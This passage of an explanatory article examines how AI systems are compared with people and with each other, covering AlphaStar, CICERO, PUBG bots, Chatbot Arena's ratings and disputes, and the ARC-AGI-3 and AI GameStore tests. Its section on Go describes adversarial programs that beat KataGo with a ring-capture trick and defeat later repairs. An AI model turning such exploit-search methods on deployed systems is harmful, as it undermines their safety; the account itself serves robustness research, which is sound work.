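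The final version of AlphaStar played 30 games as each of StarCraft II's three races, which have different units and buildings. It won 61 of the 90 games, or 68%. This is far below OpenAI Five's 99.4%, but matchmaking gave AlphaStar opponents close to its own level. Its ratings with all three races placed it in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8% of about 90,000 active ranked players on the European server.

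Two of the races show what the ratings add. AlphaStar won 18 of 30 games as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg, but its rating was 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. DeepMind calculated these ratings with Blizzard's own model, which works like Elo but uses a bell curve:

chance of winning ≈ Φ((r − r_i)/568)

Here r is the player's rating, r_i is the opponent's, and Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion. Under this model, a player who wins 60% of games is rated about 144 points above the opponents. The Terran opponents must therefore have had ratings of around 5,900, and the Zerg opponents around 5,690.

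With only 30 games, the 95% interval around a 60% win rate runs from about 42% to 78%, so each of these two ratings is uncertain by roughly 270 points either way. That is enough to change the order of the races, but even the low end of the Zerg range would be above 99.5% of ranked players.

### CICERO in a Diplomacy league

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Meta entered its system CICERO anonymously in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between August and October 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report that CICERO played 40 games against 82 people. The website told users that it had taken part in AI research, but nobody told the players that CICERO was in their games until the study was over. In a chat after one game, a player suspected that one of CICERO's accounts might be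 a bot, but other players in the league did not identify it as an AI.

CICERO's average score was 25.8%, which Bakhtin and colleagues describe as more than double its human opponents' 12.4%. But the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so anything CICERO gained lowered the human average. Seven equally strong players would average 14.3% each, and CICERO scored 1.8 times that.

CICERO finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. The first ranking compares its average score over 40 games with the averages of people who had played as few as two. A lucky player can easily reach the top of such a list after two games, so CICERO's place on it probably understates its skill. The second ranking reduces that problem but compares CICERO with only 18 people.

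CICERO also won a tournament with 21 participants. Each could play up to six games, and only their best three counted. This favoured participants who played more than three games, because they could drop their worst results. Only six participants played five or more games.

### What a rating leaves out

A rating describes a player's position within one pool. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating on the StarCraft ladder would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. The same is true of ratings that websites compute from visitors' votes. AlphaStar's 99.8% is therefore a percentile among people who had chosen to play StarCraft II competitively and were active on the European ladder in 2019, not among all StarCraft II owners or all humans.

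Early concessions also affect ratings, because the formula treats all losses the same. A player who gives up in the first minute loses as many points as one who fights to the end. If people concede sooner to an opponent they know is a famous AI, the AI's rating will rise even though it plays no better. The 100-point difference between the two ways of counting OpenAI Five's wins gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be.

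The rating also doesn't show whether opponents knew they were facing a machine. Arena teams knew, so they could try tricks that would be pointless against people. AlphaStar's and CICERO's opponents mostly played as they would have against each other. CICERO's 82 opponents filled 240 seats, so they met it about three times each on average. But they could hardly look for an AI's weaknesses without knowing they were playing an AI.

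Even with full information, a single number can't describe opponents who beat one another in a circle. Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses rock, another paper and the third scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so if they play equally often, Elo gives them equal ratings and predicts a 50% score in every match, even though the winner of each match is certain. Vinyals and colleagues say that StarCraft II has many such cycles, and they designed AlphaStar's training to cope with them. They acknowledge that the ladder games "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

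Researchers call this the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. Suppose a program always loses to opponents who know one particular strategy and beats everyone else. If one opponent in 1,000 knows the strategy, the program's average win rate is 99.9%, but its worst-case win rate is zero. Its rating will stay high until someone publishes the strategy. Public contests to break a model's safeguards also test the worst case, since one success can matter more than many failed attempts.

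### Superhuman Go programs that lost to an amateur

The clearest example of this comes from Go, where programs had been stronger than the best human players for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program, the adversary, trained to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it could keep trying until it found a weakness. Human players on the StarCraft II ladder didn't have this opportunity against AlphaStar because it played anonymously.

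The adversary learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones, and then to capture the whole ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. The adversary otherwise played weakly, and even novices can easily learn to defend against the trick.

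One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, then learned the ring strategy. In 2023, the team reported that he had used it without computer help to win convincingly against several superhuman programs. He was still not a better Go player than the professionals those programs beat, and the ring strategy works poorly against people.

OpenAI Five's results may show a milder version of the same problem. It beat the world champions and won 99.4% of its Arena games, yet one team beat it ten times. Without a record of how that team played, nobody can tell from the score whether it had found a repeatable weakness or was just very good at Dota 2. The Go wins do reflect a repeatable weakness, because the winning method works for a weaker player and against many different programs.

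Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to repair KataGo's weakness to the ring attack. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun to use, was to start a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack, including some that online Go players had found. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But after more training, which took 8% of the computing power that the defence had required, the adversary won 92% of its games with a slight variation on the same trick. Another adversary won 91% with a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

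For the second repair, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat nearly every attack it had seen. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games when KataGo considered 512 positions per move, well above the number it needs to play at a superhuman level. KataGo was harder to beat when it searched further ahead, so the training had given it some protection.

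For the third repair, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks. None of the three repairs withstood newly trained adversaries, and Tseng and colleagues found that a human expert could copy attacks on the versions of KataGo that had trained against ring attacks.

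These results show that training against the known attack didn't teach the program the general idea. A public game can therefore miss weaknesses in a repaired system. If the developer of a repaired KataGo had invited the public to try the original trick, the program could have won every game. Only opponents with the time and means to search for a new attack would have exposed the remaining weakness.

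### PUBG's bots and the people who kept playing

Whether people stay to search for a weakness depends partly on the opponent. Teams in the Arena played an average of two games, which suggests that many visitors stopped playing after losing once or twice. In PUBG: Battlegrounds, a shooting game in which dozens of players compete to be the last one alive, beginners kept losing and leaving, so the developers added weak bots to some matches in 2020.

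In *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu followed 3,798 players for 36 weeks around the change. Players who met bots played 49.3% longer each week than players who didn't, and joined 16.7% more games, according to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026). The effect was larger among novices. The bots were unlabelled, and Yang suggests that beginners took their wins as signs of improvement, which might not happen if the bots were obviously artificial.

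Nobody assigned players to the bots at random, so the researchers used difference-in-differences. They measured how much play changed among people who had started to meet bots, then subtracted the change over the same weeks among people who had played only human opponents. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a game update or the general effect of the pandemic. The result is the effect of the bots only if play in both groups would have changed by the same amount without them.

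*Online Appendices for "Interlopers or Catalysts?"* contains many checks on that assumption. Before the researchers matched similar players, the group that met bots had averaged about a third more playing time. The result held after matching. The researchers also calculated that the increase in playing time would stop being statistically significant if an unmeasured trait, perhaps having more free time that summer, made one player's odds of entering bot matches about 1.8 times those of an otherwise similar player.

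A more specific problem is that people entered the bot group in the week of their first match with bots, so they had to be playing that week. In most weeks, the typical player in the sample didn't play at all. Play would therefore seem to jump in that first week even if the bots had no effect. The appendix shows such a jump in the share of games played with friends, which rose by about 33 percentage points in the first week and then stayed 8 to 11 points above its earlier level. The later weeks are better evidence, but people often play in bursts and are more likely to run into bots during one.

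The size of the effect also depends on the calculation. The 16.7% increase in games comes from a model that uses logarithms, which handles weeks with no play badly. A model better suited to counts gives an increase of 78%. The estimated increase is only about one game a month and two and a half minutes of play a week, because most people in the sample played very little. All these estimates show an increase, so the bots probably did keep some people playing, but the figure of about 50% is not a precise measure of the effect.

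PUBG's bots were deliberately weak, so the study doesn't show how a very strong AI affects its opponents. If strong AIs drive beginners away, win rates can rank a stronger system below a weaker one. Suppose one system beats beginners 95% of the time and experts 60% of the time, while another beats them 80% and 55% of the time. Each starts with equal numbers of beginners and experts. If the stronger system drives away four-fifths of its beginners, the weaker one keeps all its players, and those who remain play equally often, the stronger system wins 66% of its games and the weaker one 67.5%.

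## Chatbot Arena: public votes on changing models

Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge contests between language models rather than playing against them. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. A high rank means that visitors preferred a model's answers to those of other models, not that the model is better than people at anything.

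The research group LMSYS and a laboratory at UC Berkeley started Chatbot Arena in 2023. LMSYS (2024) reported more than 800,000 votes on over 90 models. The site later became LMArena and then, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained*, became Arena on 28 January 2026. By then it was a company, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported annualised revenue of $100 million from its paid evaluation service. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) put its value at $3.1 billion in October 2026.

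Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, sets out the current rules. The leaderboard lists only models the public can use, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes, usually more, before it gets a score.

### Turning votes into ratings

To adjust for the strength of each model's opponents, the site started with Elo ratings and then switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength βi and assumes that

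P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(βj − βi))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. The curve is the same as Elo's, in different units. But Elo adjusts two ratings after every game, while the Bradley–Terry method finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together.

For example, if model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 70% against C, the gap in strength between A and B is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and the gap between B and C is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. The gap between A and C is the sum, about 1.25, so A should win 1/(1 + e^(−1.25)), or 78%, of its votes against C, even if no visitor has compared the two. One unit of β is about 174 points on the Elo scale, so A is 70 points above B and 218 above C.

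This prediction works only if each model has a single, stable strength and the votes come from comparable prompts and voters. If programmers cast most of the votes on A and B, and people who wanted poems cast most of the votes on B and C, we learn little about how A compares with C by adding the two gaps. The pairings must also link all the models, directly or through others, and nobody may choose which scores to publish after seeing them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site did not meet several of these conditions.

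### Who votes, and on what

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes that were cast between May 2023 and August 2024 and released by the site. The votes came from about 492,000 identifiers based on network addresses, an average of fewer than four votes each. Identifiers don't correspond exactly to people, because an office can share one address and one person can use several. On the model pairs that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, the busiest 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes, and 57% of the votes were on English prompts.

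The log has no information on voters' age, education or occupation. A smaller site for the Basque language required voters to register their education and their level of Basque. It gathered 12,890 votes from about 1,680 people in two weeks, and most of them had at least a bachelor's degree (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*). The site offered prizes for activity, which attracted dishonest voters trying to cast as many votes as possible, and the organisers had to find and ban them.

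Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, so they decide what the ranking measures. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, about a third of prompts count as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level. The overall rating therefore depends mostly on easier requests. Arena also removes some votes. In July 2025, its limit on very common prompts cut about 10% of votes. A separate filter flagged just under 4% because visitors had tried to find out which model they were talking to. Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

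A single overall rating can hide opposite preferences among groups of voters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) examines about 136,000 votes from April to July 2025 and identifies pairs of models that rank in opposite order in different language groups, such as Chinese, Polish, Russian and English. For those pairs, the overall winner depends on how many people voted in each language.

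Chen and colleagues' log contains only conversations that ended in a vote, so you can't tell from it how many people read both answers and left. Someone who gets a good answer may copy it and close the page without voting. If a model won 60% of its votes but half of its conversations ended without one, its share across all conversations could be anywhere from 30% to 80% under the worst-case bounds used for RogueAI. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two models, but it leaves out those in which the user skips the vote.

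### A leaderboard with a chosen crowd

The recruitment service Prolific built a leaderboard called HUMAINE, which uses recruited participants instead of whoever chooses to vote. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe paying 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. They recruited from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Participants chose their own topic, but had to exchange at least three messages with both models before judging them.

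The researchers then weighted the results to match census figures. For example, a model might win 60% of votes from people under 35 and 45% from everyone older. If four out of five voters on the site were under 35, it would win 57% overall, but only 50% after weighting to match a population where one adult in three is under 35.

Age made the biggest difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because each group made only about 130 to 190 comparisons per model. But chance would also affect ranks within ethnic groups, which differed from the overall ranks by less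 than half as much.

Weighting corrects only for the traits used to compute the weights. A 60-year-old who takes online studies for money may use chatbots differently from other 60-year-olds, and weighting by age doesn't correct for that. HUMAINE also covers only two countries. But unlike with Arena, readers can see whose preferences the ranking describes and check whether groups disagree.

### Votes for length, confidence and agreement

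The HUMAINE participants judged several qualities separately. They chose a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when picking an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary chats rarely give people a reason to test those qualities. An overall vote on the same kind of chat is therefore weak evidence about safety.

Preference votes may be weak evidence of accuracy too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE but 13th on HELM, a set of automated tests. Petrova and colleagues cite earlier research in which people favoured answers that were assertive or agreed with them, and gave too little weight to factual errors. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly concludes that preference votes reward answers that seem helpful but put little pressure on models to be correct, honest or safe. Visitors often ask about things they don't know, so they can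 easily vote for an answer that is confident but wrong.

Arena adjusts its ordinary chat ratings for the style of the answers. The usual way to do this is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(βj − βi − γx))

Here x is a difference in style, such as how much longer i's answer is, and γ is how strongly that difference affects votes. The fit estimates γ along with the strengths. If the longer of two otherwise equal answers won 57% of votes, the extra length would add about 49 points. A model that led a rival by 70 points on the raw votes, and always wrote answers that much longer, would lead by only 21 after the adjustment.

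Whether 21 is the better figure depends on why people liked the longer answers. The adjustment removes a distortion if those answers were padded, but it takes away credit the model deserved if they contained more useful detail. It also can't correct for anything that nobody has measured, and agreement with the user is much harder to count than words. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and returned to the unadjusted formula for its search leaderboard.

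The comparisons that Arena inserted into ordinary chats had their own biases. Voters tended to favour the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had just been using. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model.

### The best of 27 versions

Singh and colleagues audited Chatbot Arena using about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that had submitted its own models to the leaderboard, and they write that this experience prompted the study.

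"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly alleges that some companies could test many unreleased versions of their models under anonymous labels, see the scores and publish only the best. It found 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 including versions on the site's separate leaderboard for images. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories.

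Picking the best of several scores overstates a model's strength, even if all the versions are identical. A rating based on 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of 27 such ratings for identical versions would be about 22 points too high on average.

To estimate the effect, Singh and colleagues simulated versions with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the best score as the number of versions grew. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. The first result therefore requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among versions, and the second requires about 27.

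LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, so the simulation doesn't show how large the real effect is. The criticism is fair. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size. By the same rough calculation as before, the best of 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each would score about 14 points too high.

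Singh and colleagues also tested this on Chatbot Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error. That is correct, since the 95% interval for the 17-point gap runs from about −13 to 47. But a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from chance, so the reply doesn't answer the criticism. The 38-point gap between the two larger models has an interval of about 4 to 72, so at least some of it is probably real.

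LMArena sees no problem with real gains, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Suppose the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measured rating has a standard error of 11. The winner's score would be about 46 points above the average version, of which about 35 points would be a real advantage with Arena's voters and 11 would be luck. New votes after release would gradually remove the 11 points but not the 35. A rival that submitted only one version had no chance to gain those 35 points, and they may not carry over to people who use the model for something else.

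In its reply, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, scores would carry a "provisional" label until 2,000 new votes came in. In September 2025 it adopted a broader rule. Any model tested anonymously before its release now has a "preliminary" score until it receives enough votes after the release.

### The other charges

| Charge by Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply | What remains disputed |
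|---|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few preferred companies test many versions. | The rules have been public since March 2024 and apply to everyone. Cohere itself tested nine models in early 2025. | Whether smaller laboratories knew that they could test several versions. LMArena promised to state this explicitly, and Arena's rules now do. |
| Single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons. For Reka, a small company, the maximum was 3.3%. | The site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. | Whether this justifies giving some companies far more of the public's prompts and votes. |
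| Fully open-source models received only 8.9% of the data. | Open models received 40.9%. | Very little. Singh and colleagues' own figure is 38.6% if it includes models with public weights but more restrictive licences. |
| Training on the site's data raised a model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. | ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result isn't about human votes. | How much such training helps with human voters. |
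| The site retired 205 models without notice and officially listed only 47 as retired. | It would explain retirement more clearly and mark retired models. | Whether the old ratings of retired models are still comparable with new ones. |

If the Bradley–Terry assumptions held, unequal sampling would make the ratings of rarely shown models less precise but would not bias any ratings. It matters more because it gives some companies more potential training data, since a company that serves its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it. The ArenaHard experiment suggests that such data is valuable. ArenaHard scores closely track Arena ratings across existing models, but this correlation could weaken once a company trains a model specifically on the site's prompts.

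### Llama 4 on the leaderboard and Llama 4 for download

In April 2025, the leaderboard included a Meta model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which was different from the Llama 4 Maverick that people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. The Decoder reports that this version did significantly worse.

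The votes may have been sound, since visitors did prefer the experimental model's answers. But the score was of little use for judging the model they could download.

Arena now removes a model it tested before release if the public version differs. However, its rules still let the company choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the visitor's question. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, a different prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Developers who use a listed model with their own instructions may therefore get quite different answers from the ones its rank is based on.

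### One name, several versions

The Llama 4 problem was two models with similar names at the same time. Version drift is the same problem spread over time. For example, a model called Atlas plays 800 games and wins 40% of them. Its developer then replaces it with a better version under the same name, which wins 60% of its first 200 games. The leaderboard adds them up:

(800 × 0.40 + 200 × 0.60)/1,000 = 44%

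The combined win rate is 44%, which is not the true rate of either version. Its 95% interval, about 41% to 47%, looks narrow but contains neither true rate. Against an equally rated pool of opponents, the combined score underrates the new version by about 112 Elo points. More games would correct this very slowly, since the new version would have to play 15,200 games before the combined win rate reached 59%.

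Operators can fix this by giving each version its own entry, but only if they know that the version has changed. Of the 129 models in Chen and colleagues' log, 33 were dated snapshots that the developers had promised not to change and 73 had published, fixed weights. The other 23 were names that could point to different models over time, and about 30% of all votes involved at least one of them. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou documented such a change in ChatGPT, whose underlying model handled some tasks differently in June 2023 than in March.

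According to Arena's changelog, in March 2026 the site added a date to the name of an older version of the image model grok-imagine-image and gave the plain name to the latest version. Comparing the plain name's February and April scores would therefore mean comparing two models. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's claude-fable-5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The model had been on some of those leaderboards since 10 June. No reason is given in the changelog entry, but restarting the count is right when earlier votes no longer apply to the current model.

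A model with fixed weights can still give different answers, because a host can change the system prompt, the randomness setting or the maximum length of a reply. Arena has listed the same image model as separate entries when different companies hosted it. In August 2026, it switched the scores of two Cosmos3 image models from an outside host's service to the developer's own.

Retiring models causes a related problem, because a retired model keeps a rating based on the prompts of its time. For example, an old model might win 70% of votes against a rival on casual questions and 40% on coding. When 80% of prompts are casual, it wins 64% overall, which puts it 100 points ahead. If the site retires it and coding grows to 80% of prompts, the old model would now win only 46% and be 28 points behind. But it no longer receives votes, so its rating still reflects the earlier lead. Singh and colleagues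 warn that prompts on the site have changed over time, and that removing models unevenly can split the comparisons into groups with too few links between them.

Arena says it reweights votes so that its scores remain unbiased no matter how often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for a model being shown rarely, but a model removed last year still has no votes on this year's prompts.

The site also changes its methods. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from the comparisons it had inserted into ordinary chats, and it planned to add votes from earlier months gradually. These chats had longer and harder prompts and more coding, so Arena warned that scores might shift slightly. A model's rating could therefore change that month without any change to the model.

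### The judges change as well

To measure whether voters had changed, Chen and colleagues kept only the 1.26 million votes in which both models had fixed versions, and followed the same pairs over time. For a given pair, the share of voters who answered "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in each of 14 pairs with enough votes in both 2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

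Harder prompts explain only a small part of this rise. It was still 1.63 points a month after adjustment for language, subject and difficulty, and 1.30 among easy English prompts. Votes from the same identifiers became harsher over time, and newcomers' first votes were harsher in 2024 than in 2023. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as AI improved. The log doesn't contain the prompts, so it can't show whether they also became harder in ways that the difficulty labels missed.

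Judging by their "both are bad" votes, 17 of the 18 most-judged fixed models appeared to get worse, even though they had not changed. People's choices between two answers were much more stable. In 2024, when people picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about 66.5% of the time, with no trend up or down. This supports the site's decision to rank models by comparison rather than by a score out of ten.

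Harsher voters can still change the gaps between ratings. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as a tie, giving each model half a win. During 2024, the share of votes with a winner fell by about 14 percentage points. If it fell from 70% to 56% while the stronger model kept winning 66.5% of those votes, its lead would shrink from about 82 rating points to 65, and the weaker model would seem to be catching up.

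Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using other fixed models as a reference. For each model, they used pairs that didn't include it to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted that amount. This cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The method needs reference models that stay available and unchanged, which favours models with published weights, since companies can withdraw the others at any time.

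## Unfamiliar video games and the human score that AI must match

Chatbot Arena ranks models against one another, so it can't show whether any of them matches a person. Two sets of video games from early 2026, ARC-AGI-3 and AI GameStore, compare models with people directly. People and models play the same unfamiliar games separately, and the models are measured against the human score. Both projects recruited their human players instead of relying on whoever visited a website, but the researchers still had to choose which of those players the models would have to match.

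### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody tells them the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The official scores for commercial models come from 55 private ones, and a competition uses the other 55.

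ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* reports that more than 1,200 public visitors played over 3,900 games in a 2025 preview. The human standard comes instead from tests described in the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). For these tests, 486 members of the public came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They earned $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game. Each person had one attempt per game and was asked to stop after 20 minutes, with a hard limit of 30.

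The score for a level depends on the number of actions, and thinking time doesn't count. If h is the human baseline and a is the model's number of actions, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The designers squared the ratio to penalise models that try options blindly. An unfinished level scores zero, later levels count for more, and no game score can exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a model finishes the first three of five levels, using twice the baseline number of actions on each. The levels have weights of 1 to 5, so its score for the game is

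0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 10%

even though it completed 60% of the levels.

At launch, h was the number of actions the second-best person took on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation soon switched to the median player because, on at least one level, a lucky early choice could set a target that later players could not reach by reasoning alone. The foundation also raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. Together the two changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

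The "median player" is the median of those who completed the level, not of everyone who started the game. If four people complete a level, ARC Prize uses the third fastest. By the same rule, it would use the slower of two.

### From under 1% to 100%

The best of four leading models scored 0.37% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The revised technical report gives a top score of 0.50%, for a different model. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows how quickly the top score changed.

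| Date (2026) | Model | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 2.82% in October.

Part of the jump between July and September came from a change in the harness, the software that passes each frame of the game to the model and sends back its move. In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* objected to the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Letting GPT-5.6 keep that reasoning, and summarising old history instead of cutting it off, tripled its score. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up kept comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's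 *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

By September, ARC Prize was reporting scores both in the standard harness and with a "provider adapter" that keeps the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter, the model scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6's standard-harness score of 7.8%. When both models used the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's perfect score also came with an adapter.

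### Playing the same game through a different window

Letting a model keep its reasoning arguably makes its situation more like a person's, since people remember what they worked out a minute ago. One remaining difference is that people saw a coloured picture, while models received 4,096 numbers as text. ARC Prize says that both received identical information, which may be true of the content but not of the format.

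In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 the games as pictures rather than numbers. It scored 47% on the 25 public games, compared with 13% in ARC Prize's own test with numbers. The two tests accessed the model in different ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of pictures alone. With the researchers' full harness, which lets the model look back at any earlier frame, it scored 99% with pictures and almost as well with numbers. Pictures may therefore help mostly by saving memory, because a picture takes up about a thirteenth as much of the model's context window as the same frame in numbers.

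The public games came out before these models did, so Han and colleagues cannot rule out that the models had trained on them. ARC Prize keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard partly for this reason. ARC Prize also found that a harness built around a few games could fail on others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. GPT-6's score with the adapter is stronger evidence because it comes from private games and the adapter was not designed for them.

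The limits on play also differed. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn only 4%. But a stopped model also can't play the later levels, which count for more. When Han and colleagues relaxed the limits on actions and running time, GPT-5.6's score with pictures rose from 47% to 52%.

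With the adapter, GPT-6 used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But people had a reason to hurry, because they earned $5 for each game they solved in a fixed session and nothing extra for using few actions. Pressing a button is the quickest way to find out what it does, whereas a model can think for a long time before it presses anything without lowering its score. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-6 needed less experience of each game than people did, but not that it learned in less time or at lower cost. At high reasoning effort, its run with the adapter cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

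ARC Prize does not treat these scores as proof of artificial general intelligence. It says the games have fixed rules and clear end points, unlike most of the world.

### AI GameStore: two minutes at a time

Ying and colleagues built AI GameStore from popular games on Apple's App Store and on Steam, a store for computer games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote simplified versions, which the researchers played and corrected. Each of the 106 participants played ten of the 100 games, so about eleven people played each game. The researchers set the median human score for each game to 100 on a common scale.

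Seven models played every game three times. The software paused the game after each second of play, sent the model recent screenshots and the model's own notes, and waited for five sets of key presses. It did this 120 times, which gave the models two minutes of game time. In real time, they took 12 to 18 times as long as people.

The best model, GPT-5.2, scored about 8% of the human median, although the differences among the top six were not statistically significant. All the models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out hidden rules. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, GPT-5.2 kept trying a pour that the rules did not allow. In a game based on Angry Birds, it often fired horizontally, as if there were no gravity, or away from the target. Slow reactions can't explain the whole gap, because the models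 did about as badly on games where timing mattered little.

The 8% is not a share of the points that people earned. It is a geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 game scores together and takes the hundredth root. Ying and colleagues counted any score below 1 as 1. Suppose a model exactly matched the median person on 65 games and got nowhere on 35. Its ordinary average would be about 65, but its geometric mean would be

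100^0.65 × 1^0.35 ≈ 20

With a floor of 0.1 instead of 1, it would be 9, so the choice of floor matters a lot for models that fail completely at a third of the games.

Later systems did much better. GPT-5.6 with the VISTA harness scored 120, 149 and 140 in three runs of the ten public games, all above the human score of 100. But a geometric mean can overstate a model's performance, because a single game can count for up to 10,000. A model that scored 95 on nine games and 10,000 on the tenth would get 151, despite doing worse than the median person on all but one game. The public games may have been in the training data here too.

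### How new is a new game?

Both projects let people play each game only once, so no one could practice as regular players did on turingtest.live. Players could still learn during that one attempt, which is part of what the games are meant to test.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | AI GameStore |
|---|---|---|
| Practice within an attempt | People could restart the current level | People could restart within the two minutes |
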